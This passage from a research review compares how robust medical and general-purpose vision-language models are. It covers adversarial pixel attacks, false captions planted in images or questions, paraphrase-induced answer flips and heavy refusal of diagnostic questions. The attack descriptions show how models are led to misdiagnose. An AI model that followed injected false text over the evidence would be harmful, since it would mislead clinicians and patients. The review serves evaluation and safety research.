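Shiroshima and Takemoto take the first column as a sign that medical training makes a model more resistant, but it rests on only 18 cases. Repeating an attack on the same image adds little independent evidence. With 18 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval around MedGemma's 38% would run from about 20% to 61%, which includes the results for Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5. The paper's abstract also gives no miss rates without an attack, so MedGemma's figure can't be corrected the way Reka Core's can.

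The second column shows the opposite pattern, with both Claude models much harder to fool than MedGemma with altered images. These were transfer attacks, in which the attacker works out the pixel changes on freely available models and hopes they also work on the target. Anyone can download MedGemma, so an attacker can also work out the changes on MedGemma itself, and those attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. The researchers had no such access to the commercial models. Hospitals often want a model they can run on their own computers, but that choice makes this kind of attack easier. The added risk comes from publishing the model's weights, not from medical training.

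Keeping a model's weights secret gives only limited protection. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* (2026) describes image attacks that need only the scores a model assigns to its possible next words. On multiple-choice medical questions, the attacks changed more than 40% of the initially correct answers. The targets were MedGemma in two sizes and Qwen3-VL 4B, a general-purpose model. The experiment counted only answers that were correct before the attack, so a model's initial mistakes couldn't make it look resistant.

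### Attacks that transfer between models

*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these comparisons, covering six models and 1,000 medical images. Its attack alters only parts of the image that don't matter for the diagnosis. A judge model then scores how far the attacked model's findings moved from its original ones to different but plausible ones, where 0 means the attack failed. The table shows the overall scores and those for three types of scan.

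| Model | Kind | All scans | Chest X-ray | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 8B | general | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | general | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | medical | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | general | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| MedVLM-R1 | medical | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

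The two medical models had very different results. MedVLM-R1 was the least affected overall, while BioMedLlama-Vision was the most affected of the six models on chest X-rays and MRI but the least affected on mammograms. Ghosh and colleagues credit MedVLM-R1's result to its training in step-by-step reasoning, which Gemini 2.5 Pro also has. They may be right, but the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of medical training or other differences among the six models.

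BioMedLlama-Vision's low score on mammograms may be another case of incapacity. All six attack methods in the study did badly against it there, although all six worked well on its MRI answers. The judge compares a model's answers with its own earlier answers and not with the correct diagnosis, so a model that describes every mammogram in the same way would score close to 0. The judge also marks an attack down heavily if the answer names the wrong type of scan, and a model that often misnames mammograms would benefit from that. (The study's ultrasound results for BioMedLlama-Vision and GPT-5 carry the unexplained label "predicted", so it is unclear whether anyone measured them.)

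### Two studies with matched pairs

None of the comparisons between medical and general-purpose models discussed so far used a matched pair. VSF-Med tested LLaVA-Med without LLaVA, and Shiroshima and Takemoto tested MedGemma without Gemma 3, the general-purpose model that shares its starting point. Two other studies tested a model before and after medical training, and their results differ sharply.

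Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMed-R1*, trained Qwen3-VL 4B on about 71,000 questions from OmniMedVQA, which covers eight types of medical image. They tested it on other OmniMedVQA questions, with and without pixel changes calculated to cause errors. Training raised accuracy on clean images from 78.0% to 95.4% but lowered accuracy under attack from 59.5% to 26.1%. The accuracy drop caused by the attack grew from 18.5 points to 69.4, so a hospital comparing only clean scores would have chosen the model that was less accurate under attack.

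The size of that gap is uncertain. The comparison is fair only if the researchers calculated the pixel changes separately for each model, since changes designed for the trained model would hurt it most. The original model's scores for each type of image are also all whole percentages, which suggests that it was tested on far fewer questions. The training was also narrow, teaching the model to answer questions from one collection. MedGemma 4B, whose medical training was far broader, fell only from 68.8% to 54.4% in the same study, so the collapse may come from narrow training in general rather than from medical content.

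Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Aloe-Vision*, trained two sizes of Qwen2-VL on data that was about 70% medical and the rest general. They then tested the models by adding false information to medical images or questions. Their test also includes wrong suggestions from the user, which are a separate problem. In the classification task, the model chooses a label for the whole image, and random guessing scores 41.7%. In the detection task, it identifies the right region, and guessing scores 25%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

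| Task and false information | Qwen2-VL 7B | Aloe-Vision 7B | Qwen2-VL 72B | Aloe-Vision 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, none | 51.6 | 59.6 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| Classification, caption in the image | 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Classification, caption in the question | 2.4 | 15.0 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Detection, none | 65.1 | 69.1 | 78.4 | 72.5 |
| Detection, caption in the image | 16.5 | 66.4 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
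| Detection, caption in the question | 8.5 | 10.3 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Detection, wrong legend | 22.6 | 34.4 | 8.7 | 9.4 |

Medical training improved every score for the smaller model. For the larger one, it helped slightly with classification and mostly hurt detection. Nearly all the scores under attack are far below chance, which means the models followed the false text over the image. GPT-5.2 did little better, falling from 70.2% to 6.4% on classification when the false caption was in the image. This kind of medical training seems to make a model slightly more resistant at best, and the model is still unusable when the accompanying text is wrong.

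The one large gain is hard to interpret. A false caption in the image barely affected Aloe-Vision 7B's detection score, which was 66.4%, but a false caption in the question cut it to 10.3%. If medical training had taught the model to rely on the image more than the text, that training should have helped in both cases. The model may instead have become worse at reading words inside images, or less likely to use them. Guasch-Martí and colleagues had filtered out low-quality training examples, including some with the answer written on the image, which could have had that effect. But Aloe-Vision 72B was trained on the same filtered data and scored only 4.0% in the same test.

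## Rephrased chest X-ray questions: the PSF-Med test

False captions and injected instructions are meant to mislead a model, but innocently rewording a question can also reverse its answer. MedGemma-4B answered yes when asked whether an X-ray showed a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), but no when asked whether the same X-ray contained "radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung". *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) measured how often such reversals happen. On one collection of X-rays, medical models changed their answers after 6.7% to 36.8% of rewordings, depending on the model. The test doesn't show whether general-purpose models are more consistent, and a medical model can be consistent partly because its answers depend little on the scan.

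### How the test works

PSF-Med has 26,850 questions about 9,785 chest X-rays. The questions are drawn from MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital (3,266 questions); PadChest, a Spanish collection (14,935); and VinDr-CXR, from hospitals in Hanoi (8,649). About 81% of all the questions ask whether a particular finding is present.

GPT-4 wrote five or six rewordings of each question. GPT-5-mini then checked them and kept only those it judged to have the same yes/no answer as the original question for every possible chest X-ray. That left 92,856 rewordings, about 3.5 per question. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated the check on 500 pairs and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 458 (91.6%).

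A radiologist might still object to some of the rewordings. The researchers' examples replace "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", and "atelectasis", in which part of the lung has lost its air, with "lung collapse". A patient can have atelectasis without a pneumothorax, so a model could correctly answer no to a question about a pneumothorax and yes to its rewording about a collapsed lung.

In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that not every PSF-Med rewording preserves the answer. For example, "Is X present?" and "Can you rule out X?" should get opposite replies. The experiment used 861 PadChest questions with 4,251 rewordings, of which 750 (18%) changed the question in this or a similar way. Clinicians audited a sample of the benchmark but individually reviewed a rewording for only 28 of the 861 questions.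 The doubtful rewordings made little difference in this experiment. The model tested, a version of MedGemma-4B fine-tuned for consistency, changed its answer on 114 questions with all the rewordings and on 107 without the doubtful ones.

PSF-Med defines a flip for each question:

$$\text{Flip}(M,q)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M(p)\neq M(q) \text{ for at least one rewording } p\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

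M(q) is the model's answer to the original question, and M(p) is its answer to a rewording. The flip rate is the average over all questions. It compares each rewording only with the original, but when the researchers compared every pair of wordings on 500 questions, the models ranked in the same order.

A flip rate defined this way depends on how many rewordings each question has. Suppose each rewording independently changes the answer 10% of the time. The chance that none of three rewordings changes the answer is 0.9³, or about 73%, so 27% of questions flip. With five rewordings, 41% flip, even though each rewording is no more likely to change the answer.

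MedGemma-4B shows the same effect. Its answer flipped on 12.4% of questions with three rewordings, 15.1% with four and 18.2% with five. A single rewording changed its answer 4.8% of the time on average, which would produce rates of 13.7%, 17.9% and 21.8% if flips were independent. The real rates are lower because some questions flip repeatedly and others never do. Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that a small change of wording changes the answer when the model is nearly undecided between yes and no.

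Some flips start from near-certainty, though. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) describes an X-ray for which MedGemma-4B gave yes more than 6,000 times the probability of no when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lung). When asked "Is pleural fluid present?", it gave no about twice the probability of yes.

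### What the models did

The main results cover ten models, including two fine-tuned versions of MedGemma-4B that flipped less often than the original on MIMIC-CXR. The table gives percentages for the other eight. LLaVA-Rad is a version of LLaVA trained on radiology reports, and CheXOne is a chest X-ray model that reasons before answering.

| Model | Kind | Accuracy, MIMIC-CXR | Flips, MIMIC-CXR | Flips, PadChest | Flips, VinDr-CXR |
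|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | medical | 88.3 | 6.7 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| LLaVA-Rad | medical | 82.9 | 9.9 | – | 12.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | medical | 76.7 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 12.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | medical | – | 11.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| CheXOne | medical | 65.4 | 13.3 | 10.3 | 14.7 |
| RadFM | medical | – | 36.8 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-5-mini (500 hardest questions) | general | 52.0 | 19.3 | 8.7 | 11.8 |
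| Claude Haiku 4.5 (500 hardest questions) | general | 62.8 | 22.8 | – | – |

These rates are the share of rewordings that changed the answer, although the paper defines the flip rate as a share of questions. MIMIC-CXR questions have 2.7 rewordings on average. If flips were independent, MedGemma-4B's rate of 6.7% would mean that at least one rewording changed its answer on about 17% of questions. For MedGemma-27B, with a rate of 10.6%, the share would be about 26%.

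Among the medical models, RadFM flipped more than five times as often as MedGemma-4B on the MIMIC-CXR questions. The larger 27-billion-parameter MedGemma and the newer MedGemma 1.5 also flipped more often than MedGemma-4B.

The last two rows can't be compared with the rest because the researchers ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 only on the 500 questions where the most models had flipped. Their conclusion that general-purpose models "are not immune" is fair, but a reader who ranks the rows by flip rate will wrongly conclude that nearly all the medical models are steadier than these two.

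It isn't clear how much this selection raised the two general-purpose models' rates. Models tend to flip on different questions, and the average correlation between them was only 0.07. If two models each flip on 10% of questions with that correlation, a flip by one raises the other's chance of flipping from 10% to about 16%. Questions on which several medical models flip may therefore be only moderately harder for GPT-5-mini. The medical models' rates on the same 500 questions would allow a fair comparison, but the paper doesn't report them.

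GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 5.6% on PadChest and 9.2% on VinDr-CXR. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model nearly always gave the opposite of the reference answer. It may have answered no to almost every question in a set where most correct answers were yes. If so, its PadChest flip rate of 8.7%, the lowest in that column, would not be evidence of robustness. LLaVA-Rad answered yes so often on PadChest that the researchers left out its result.

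### Which rewordings cause flips

Changing how a question frames the presence of a finding, such as replacing "Is there X?" with "Can X be identified?", flipped the answer most often, 25–35% of the time. Rearranging the sentence flipped it 10–15% of the time, and replacing a term with a synonym 6–8%. MedGemma-4B tended to answer yes to casual questions ("Does this show...") and no to formal ones ("Is there evidence of..."). The researchers traced this tendency partly to a single feature inside the model. Two doctors who phrase questions differently could therefore get different diagnoses for the same patient.

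The figure for framing is less certain than the others. PSF-Med classes these rewordings as "negation", and GPT-5-mini rejected 93.3% of the negation rewordings it checked. Yet the paper's breakdown by type lists 16,714 negation rewordings that passed. At that rejection rate, GPT-4 would have had to write about 250,000 of them, but it wrote at most about 161,000 rewordings of all types. The breakdown may use the label differently or date from before the check. If it dates from before the check, some of the framing flips may be correct responses to questions whose meaning had changed.

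### Steady answers that don't depend on the scan

A model that always gives the same answer never flips, so Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested how much models rely on the image, using questions about whether a finding is present. They replaced each X-ray with a blank image and counted how often the answer stayed the same, then used another patient's X-ray and counted how often the answer changed. They tested the later version of CheXagent and two sizes of MedGemma. All figures are percentages.

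| Model | Flips, real X-ray | Flips, blank image | Same answer with blank image | Answer changed with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4 | 15.2 | 85.0 | 19.6 |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2 | 44.3 | 66.4 | 30.8 |
| CheXagent | 28.1 | 29.3 | 71.2 | 26.4 |

MedGemma-27B changed its answer least often when questions were rephrased, but it also kept its answer most often when the X-ray was removed. Sadanandan and Behzadan infer that some of its consistency comes from associations between wording and answers, such as which findings usually get a yes. They suggest a trade-off between consistency and use of the image.

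CheXagent doesn't fit that trade-off. Although it was trained only to read chest X-rays, it flipped more often than MedGemma-4B and relied on the image less by both measures. Replacing the X-ray with a blank image more than doubled MedGemma-4B's flip rate, so the real image must have been keeping many of its answers consistent. CheXagent's rate hardly changed, which suggests that it flipped more often because the X-ray did little to keep its answers consistent.

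An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a model ignored the scan. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding. A perfect reader that answers no to a blank image would keep its answer in 85% of cases when the scan is replaced with a blank, the same as MedGemma-27B. Swapping in another patient's X-ray would change its answer 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 26%, of the time. The differences between models are more informative than the raw percentages, because all three answered the same questions. Even so, MedGemma-27B was slightly more accurate than MedGemma-4B on the questions with verified answers (74.8% against 71.2%). Its default answers may match how common each finding is, which would help with typical patients but cause errors with unusual ones.

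LLaVA-Rad is a much clearer case. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) gave it 732 PadChest questions, and it flipped on only 1.5% of them. For the other 98.5%, it also gave the same answer with the image removed. The model did process the image, since removing it shifted the model's confidence, but rarely by enough to change the answer. It was still 82.6% accurate, because the correct answer to about 81% of the questions was yes. A hospital that checked only accuracy and flip rate would have approved it. On 78 MIMIC-CXR questions with roughly equal numbers of yes and no answers, it flipped on 31% and gave the same answer without the image on 79%.

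Across ten combinations of model and dataset, *Consistent but Dangerous* reports a correlation of −0.89 between the flip rate and the share of answers that were both steady and unchanged when the image was removed. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a model that flips on 80% of questions can give steady answers to at most 20%. The correlation is still about −0.83 when counting all answers that stayed the same without the image, steady or not. However, six of the ten combinations involve models fine-tuned specifically for steadiness, and the study includes only two base models.

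### Why the published figures conflict

In the main results of *PSF-Med*, MedGemma-27B flips its answer more often than MedGemma-4B on MIMIC-CXR (10.6% against 6.7%), but in the image-reliance test it does so about half as often (9.4% against 18.2%). An appendix also reports a lower rate for MedGemma-27B (8.1% against 15.6%).

MedGemma-27B's 8.1% must come from different data than the 10.6%. Counting by question instead of by rewording can't explain the lower figure, because if 10.6% of rewordings change the answer, roughly 10.6% of questions or more must contain at least one change. The question counts also differ. The image-reliance test used 2,499 MIMIC-CXR questions about the presence of a finding, but the current benchmark has only 956. The appendix's breakdown by number of rewordings covers 4,998 MIMIC-CXR questions, compared with 3,266 now. The older figures probably come from a larger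 set that GPT-5-mini hadn't yet filtered.

The main results are therefore the better evidence on flips, and in them MedGemma-27B isn't the steadier model. It may still depend only weakly on the image, but the newer figures show no extra steadiness for that to explain. CheXagent has no flip rate in the main results, so its 28.1% may be based partly on rewordings that GPT-5-mini would have rejected.

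Sadanandan and Behzadan's other papers give still more rates for MedGemma-4B. The number of questions is in brackets where they state it.

| Work | Flip rate, MIMIC-CXR | Flip rate, PadChest |
|---|---|---|
| *PSF-Med*, main results | 6.7% (3,266) | 13.1% (14,935) |
| *PSF-Med*, appendix | 15.6% | 42.4% |
| *Mechanistically Guided LoRA* | 14.6% (158) | 13.6% (250) |
| *Consistent but Dangerous* | 42.9% (98) | 81.7% (861) |
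| *Predictive Entropy* | – | 74% (861) |

The choice of questions evidently matters more than most differences between models. Image preparation may matter too. The last two works each used 861 PadChest questions, but MedGemma-4B's accuracy was 42.3% in the first and 78.7% in the second. For the second, the researchers adjusted the brightness range of PadChest's files before converting them to the format the model expects. If they hadn't done this for the first, the model may have received badly rendered X-rays.

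PSF-Med also dropped answers that its software couldn't read as yes or no, such as "possibly" and "cannot determine". These made up 3.2% of MedGemma-4B's answers and 8.7% of RadFM's, although another table in the paper puts RadFM's share at 12.1% on MIMIC-CXR. The flip rate therefore leaves out cases where a model answers yes to one wording and "cannot determine" to another, an inconsistency that a doctor would still have to deal with. When the researchers put the dropped answers back and counted them as unchanged, flip rates rose by 1–3%. The models probably answered the dropped questions less consistently than the rest, which would make the published rates slightly too low.

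### Medical and general-purpose models on the same cases

Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison using brain scans in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*. They asked MedGemma-27B and three general-purpose models to tell two kinds of brain tumour apart in MRI scans of 90 patients. The models could also answer that they were unsure, and any change among the three possible answers counted as a flip. The table shows the percentage of patients whose diagnosis flipped. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for scans taken with contrast dye and the second is for T2 scans, which highlight fluid.

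| Model | Accuracy | Flips, prompt reworded | Flips, order of the two diagnoses swapped | Diagnosis given without the tumour images (dye scans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 63.3 | 3.3 / 11.1 | 6.7 / 11.1 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2 / 52.2 | 5.6 / 8.9 | 5.6 / 11.1 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 60.0 / 45.6 | 8.9 / 5.6 | 14.4 / 16.7 | 31.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 63.6 / 47.8 | 19.3 / 27.8 | 59.1 / 67.8 | 76.1 |

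MedGemma-27B was the least consistent model by a wide margin. Qwen3-VL is the most useful comparison because it is similar in size and accuracy. With 90 patients, the gap between the two after rewording is borderline for the dye scans but clear for the T2 scans. Swapping the order of the two diagnoses in the prompt changed MedGemma's answer for most patients. Some of those changes will have corrected a mistake, but on the T2 scans the swap also made 56% of its initially correct diagnoses wrong.

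The last column gives results from the brain-scan equivalent of the blank-image test. Khoramfar and colleagues removed every image that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. A neuroradiologist examined 30 of the reduced scans and said none contained enough evidence for a diagnosis. MedGemma still gave a diagnosis for 76.1% of the dye scans. In this study, the medical model was the most sensitive to wording and also diagnosed most often without evidence. Qwen3-VL isn't the model MedGemma was built from, so medical training may not be the cause. The study also used only one rewording of its prompt, and another might have produced a smaller gap.

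Pathology gives the opposite ranking, apparently because the specialised model makes little use of the image. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, reworded multiple-choice questions about microscope slides. They tested SlideChat, a pathology model, alongside the general-purpose Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 and a text-only model. Rewording left accuracy about the same for all four but changed 8–23% of the answers, with SlideChat changing the fewest. In a separate test, SlideChat scored 74.82% with the slide and 74.41% without it. Showing it the wrong slide made no measurable difference either.

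SlideChat's underlying language model, without the slide or the pathology training, scored 43.52%, close to the 40.7% from always choosing the most common answer letter. So SlideChat gained about 31 points from patterns in its training questions and almost nothing from the slides. Its answers were steady when the question itself was reworded, but about a quarter of them changed when Zhang and colleagues changed only the sentence introducing the question.

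In *PathLang*, Cheng, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested more pathology models, with better-checked wording, but no general-purpose model. Their nine models are of the older type that scores how well an image matches a description. Six pathologists wrote and reviewed equivalent descriptions of each diagnosis, such as "Nodal metastatic carcinoma" and "Metastatic carcinoma involving lymph node", and each model labelled a slide with the description that matched best. Neither BiomedCLIP, which learned from many kinds of biomedical images, nor QuiltNet, which specialises in pathology, gave any of 399 lymph-node slides the same label under all five wordings. KEEP, another pathology model, ranked first or second in accuracy on all five collections of slides when the wording varied. Specialising in pathology therefore didn't reliably make a model steadier than one with broader medical training.

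## The same model before and after medical training: Gemma and LLaVA

Two groups of researchers tested matched pairs of general-purpose and medical models, and both concluded that medical training brings no consistent benefit. Their figures support a slightly different conclusion, that the older medical models gained almost nothing, while MedGemma became more accurate than Gemma 3 but not clearly more robust.

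### Giving each model its best prompt

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared LLaVA-Med with the first version of LLaVA, the model it was built from, and Med-Flamingo with OpenFlamingo. They used eight sets of questions with fixed answers. Three covered radiology and pathology images, and the other five were exam-style questions on subjects such as pharmacy.

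The researchers suspected that earlier comparisons had used prompts that happened to suit the medical model, so they searched for the best prompt for each model. They combined 11 formats, which differed in details such as punctuation and capital letters, with 10 sets of three worked examples, and tried all 110 combinations on practice questions. They then tested each model with the combination that had worked best for it. A second test used no worked examples, so they chose only the format.

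They also checked whether each difference in accuracy could be due to chance. They redrew the test questions at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference each time. If the middle 95% of the results included zero, they called the comparison a tie.

In an extended version of the study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned both models in each pair on three of the question sets before testing them. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of question sets.

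| Test | Medical model | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | LLaVA-Med | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| No worked examples | Med-Flamingo | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Three worked examples | LLaVA-Med | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Three worked examples | Med-Flamingo | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| After fine-tuning | LLaVA-Med | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| After fine-tuning | Med-Flamingo | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The published result after fine-tuning is 16.7% wins, 66.7% ties and 16.7% losses, or one win, four ties and one loss. Jeong and colleagues warn that two models and three question sets may be too few to generalise from.

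The ties before fine-tuning are also weaker evidence than they look, because each of the five exam-style sets had only 25 test questions. If exactly one of the two models was right on 40% of them, a model would need a lead of about six questions, or 24 percentage points, to win. Many of these ties therefore mean that the test was too small to separate the models. On the pathology set, which had 3,391 questions, a lead of 3.5 percentage points was enough to give Med-Flamingo its one win.

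The study's best evidence is on how easily the choice of prompt and the scoring rule can skew a comparison. When Jeong and colleagues gave both models the prompt chosen for the medical one and counted any lead as a win, the medical models' win rate without worked examples rose from 6.3% to 62.5%, or from one of 16 comparisons to ten. The same happened with text-only models. Clinical Camel, a medical model, beat Llama 2 on none of the medical knowledge tests when each had its own best prompt, but on 54.5% of them when both used Clinical Camel's. On one of those tests, the best prompt formats for the two models differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

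Newer pairs give similar results after fine-tuning. In *Lost in the Hype*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained five medical models and their general-purpose counterparts to classify breast ultrasounds, CT scans of possible COVID-19 cases and children's chest X-rays. Three medical models built from Qwen2.5-VL 7B were then, on average, 0.6 to 1.4 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL 7B itself. MedGemma 1.5 4B scored 1.2 points above Gemma 3 4B, and the first MedGemma 4B scored 1.7 points below it. The ultrasound collection has only 780 images in total, so very few images could account for differences of this size.

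Choosing the best prompt for each model is a fair way to compare the models' knowledge, but it hides how much their performance depends on the prompt. That dependence matters in practice because a doctor won't try 110 versions of a question to find the one that works best.

### Four diagnoses and twelve prompts

McLaughlin and colleagues instead gave every model the same set of wordings. They compared Gemma 3 4B with MedGemma 4B, and LLaVA 1.6 with LLaVA-Med 1.5 (both with 7 billion parameters). The tasks were to detect brain tumours on MRI scans, pneumonia on chest X-rays, melanoma in magnified images of skin, and invasive ductal carcinoma (a breast cancer) on microscope slides. Each task had 50 images with the disease and 50 without.

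Each disease had six question wordings. Two were multiple-choice questions with the same two options in opposite orders. Two asked whether the image was normal or abnormal. One asked directly whether the disease was present, and the last added a list of signs to consider. The researchers used each wording with and without the instruction to answer in one word, which made 12 prompts and 19,200 answers.

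GPT-5.1 sorted the answers into positive, negative and refused. The refused category included unclear answers, such as "possibly", as well as outright refusals. The rule for healthy skin images is questionable because the images showed harmless moles, and a model that called a mole abnormal got the same mark as one that called it cancer.

The main score is F1:

$$F1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

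TP is the number of diseased cases the model found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of diseased cases it missed. With 50 diseased and 50 healthy cases, a model that always answers yes scores 100/150, or about 67 out of 100. One that always answers no scores 0, and random guessing scores about 50. A model can therefore score 67 without making any use of the image.

The researchers report two F1 scores, one that leaves out refusals and one that penalises them. In their tables, the second equals the first multiplied by the share of questions answered. For example, Gemma answered the direct pneumonia question correctly 15 times and wrongly once, and refused 84 times. Its F1 was 93 with refusals left out and 15 with refusals penalised.

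The table gives the percentage of correct answers, followed by the F1 score that penalises refusals. Both are averages over the six wordings with the one-word limit.

| Diagnosis | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 60 / 70 | 79 / 83 | 69 / 66 | 58 / 25 |
| Pneumonia | 45 / 54 | 70 / 59 | 56 / 35 | 50 / 44 |
| Melanoma | 32 / 42 | 58 / 60 | 50 / 36 | 49 / 38 |
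| Breast cancer | 41 / 51 | 51 / 38 | 51 / 13 | 51 / 23 |

On brain tumours, medical training appears to have helped Gemma and badly harmed LLaVA, though LLaVA-Med's F1 of 25 is an average of very different results across six wordings of the question. It scored 80 on the multiple-choice question that listed "no tumour" first, 4 when "tumour" came first, and 0 on both direct questions. It could recognise most of the tumours, but did so with only one of the wordings.

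McLaughlin and colleagues treat the breast cancer result as evidence against medical training because Gemma's F1 was higher than MedGemma's. This is misleading, since neither model could do the task. Gemma was right on only about 52% of the breast cancer questions it answered, and its F1 was higher because it answered yes more often.

Among the questions each model answered, MedGemma was right more often than Gemma on brain tumours (79% against 63%), pneumonia (70% against 59%) and melanoma (58% against 50%). LLaVA-Med did worse than LLaVA on the first two and about the same on the others. Within each pair, the results were fairly consistent across diagnoses. Google gave MedGemma far more medical data than LLaVA-Med had and also adapted its image encoder, either of which may explain why only MedGemma did better than its general-purpose counterpart. The comparison also used a later version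 of LLaVA than the one LLaVA-Med was built from, so part of LLaVA-Med's deficit may reflect general improvements to LLaVA.

### What rewording did to the pneumonia answers

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers to each pneumonia question with the one-word limit. Any refusals are in brackets.

| Wording | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, "pneumonia" first | 56 (6) | 56 | 50 | 50 |
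| Choice, "no pneumonia" first | 52 (1) | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| Is the image normal? | 56 | 70 | 55 | 50 |
| Is the image abnormal? | 51 (10) | 68 | 50 | 50 |
| Is there pneumonia? (with signs) | 41 (45) | 76 | 55 | 50 |
| Is there pneumonia? | 15 (84) | 72 (1) | 64 | 50 |

Reversing the two options raised MedGemma's score from 56% to 75%. The F1 scores, which rose from 21 to 67, show that MedGemma found six of the 50 pneumonias when "pneumonia" came first and 25 when it came second, with no false alarms either way. At least 19 patients therefore got a different diagnosis because of the order of the options. The effect is too large to attribute to the small sample.

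LLaVA-Med's steady 50% is misleading, because it gave every X-ray the same answer to any one question.

Across the four diagnoses, reversing the options changed the share of correct answers by an average of 4 points for Gemma, 9 for MedGemma, 12 for LLaVA and 10 for LLaVA-Med. Medical training roughly doubled the effect for Gemma and slightly reduced it for LLaVA. These averages understate how much the answers changed. On melanoma, LLaVA scored 49% with one order and 51% with the other, but its F1 fell from 66 to 4. It nearly always chose the second option, so it called almost every image malignant with the first order and benign with the other.

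Non-medical models are also sensitive to the order of answer options. Zhang (2026) tested seven vision-language models in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* and found that reversing the options changed 3.5% to 36% of answers on most question sets. On MMMU, a collection of university-level questions with images, it changed 30% to 45%.

### Refusals depend on the instructions

The largest difference between Gemma and MedGemma in the pneumonia table is the number of refusals. On the direct question, Gemma refused 84 times and MedGemma once. MedGemma gave 57 more correct answers than Gemma, but also 26 more wrong ones. MedGemma's F1 score implies that all 27 of its errors were missed pneumonias.

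This isn't clearly an improvement, since a refusal may do less harm than a confident mistake. Gemma answered only 16 of the questions but got 15 of them right, so someone with another way to check the remaining X-rays might prefer it.

MedGemma also stopped answering when the researchers removed the words "Answer in one word", refusing the direct pneumonia question for all 100 X-rays. Gemma stopped refusing after the same change, but it answered yes every time. The table shows the average refusal rate across all four diagnoses.

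| Model | With one-word limit | Without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 22 | 20 |
| MedGemma | 1 | 38 |
| LLaVA | 0 | 72 |
| LLaVA-Med | 0 | 11 |

(The study's detailed results average out slightly differently without the limit, at 13% for Gemma and 36% for MedGemma.)

Medical training therefore reduced refusals in the Gemma pair only when the prompt demanded a single word. In free answers, MedGemma refused more often than Gemma, and it averaged 36% correct answers, compared with 68% under the one-word limit. A hospital that tested MedGemma with one-word answers would see very different behaviour if doctors then used it as a chatbot.

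LLaVA-Med refused much less often than LLaVA when answering freely, but its extra answers were close to guesses, since on average it was right 47% of the time and wrong 42%.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), a study of text-only models, suggests that training on clinical questions rewards compliance and can weaken a model's earlier training to refuse. Some of the medical models it tested were less safe than their general-purpose counterparts, one family was safer, and the effect on MedGemma depended on the model's size. This explanation would fit the results for the LLaVA pair, but it doesn't explain why MedGemma refused so often in free answers.

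### How far the results can be trusted

With 100 images per task, each percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points. Averaging over six wordings doesn't reduce this much because the images stay the same. MedGemma's advantage over Gemma on brain tumours is probably real, but most of the differences on melanoma and breast cancer could be due to chance.

All four models are also small. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests for language models, found that the order of answer options affected even the strongest models but tended to affect smaller ones more. The benefit of medical training may also depend on size. In *MedProb* (2026), a study of models' internal states, MedGemma 4B was clearly ahead of Gemma 4B, but the two 27B models were nearly level.

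McLaughlin and colleagues deliberately used simpler prompts than the ones in MedGemma's medical training, which may also have lowered its scores. With prompts that Google had chosen, MedGemma 4B had an average F1 of 88.9 for five conditions on MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*. Those images and conditions were different from McLaughlin's, so the prompts may explain only part of the difference in scores. The simpler prompts are a good objection to treating McLaughlin's results as a measure of MedGemma's medical knowledge, but a much weaker one to treating them as a measure of its robustness, because doctors don't know which wordings its developers used.

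### Pairs tested later in 2026

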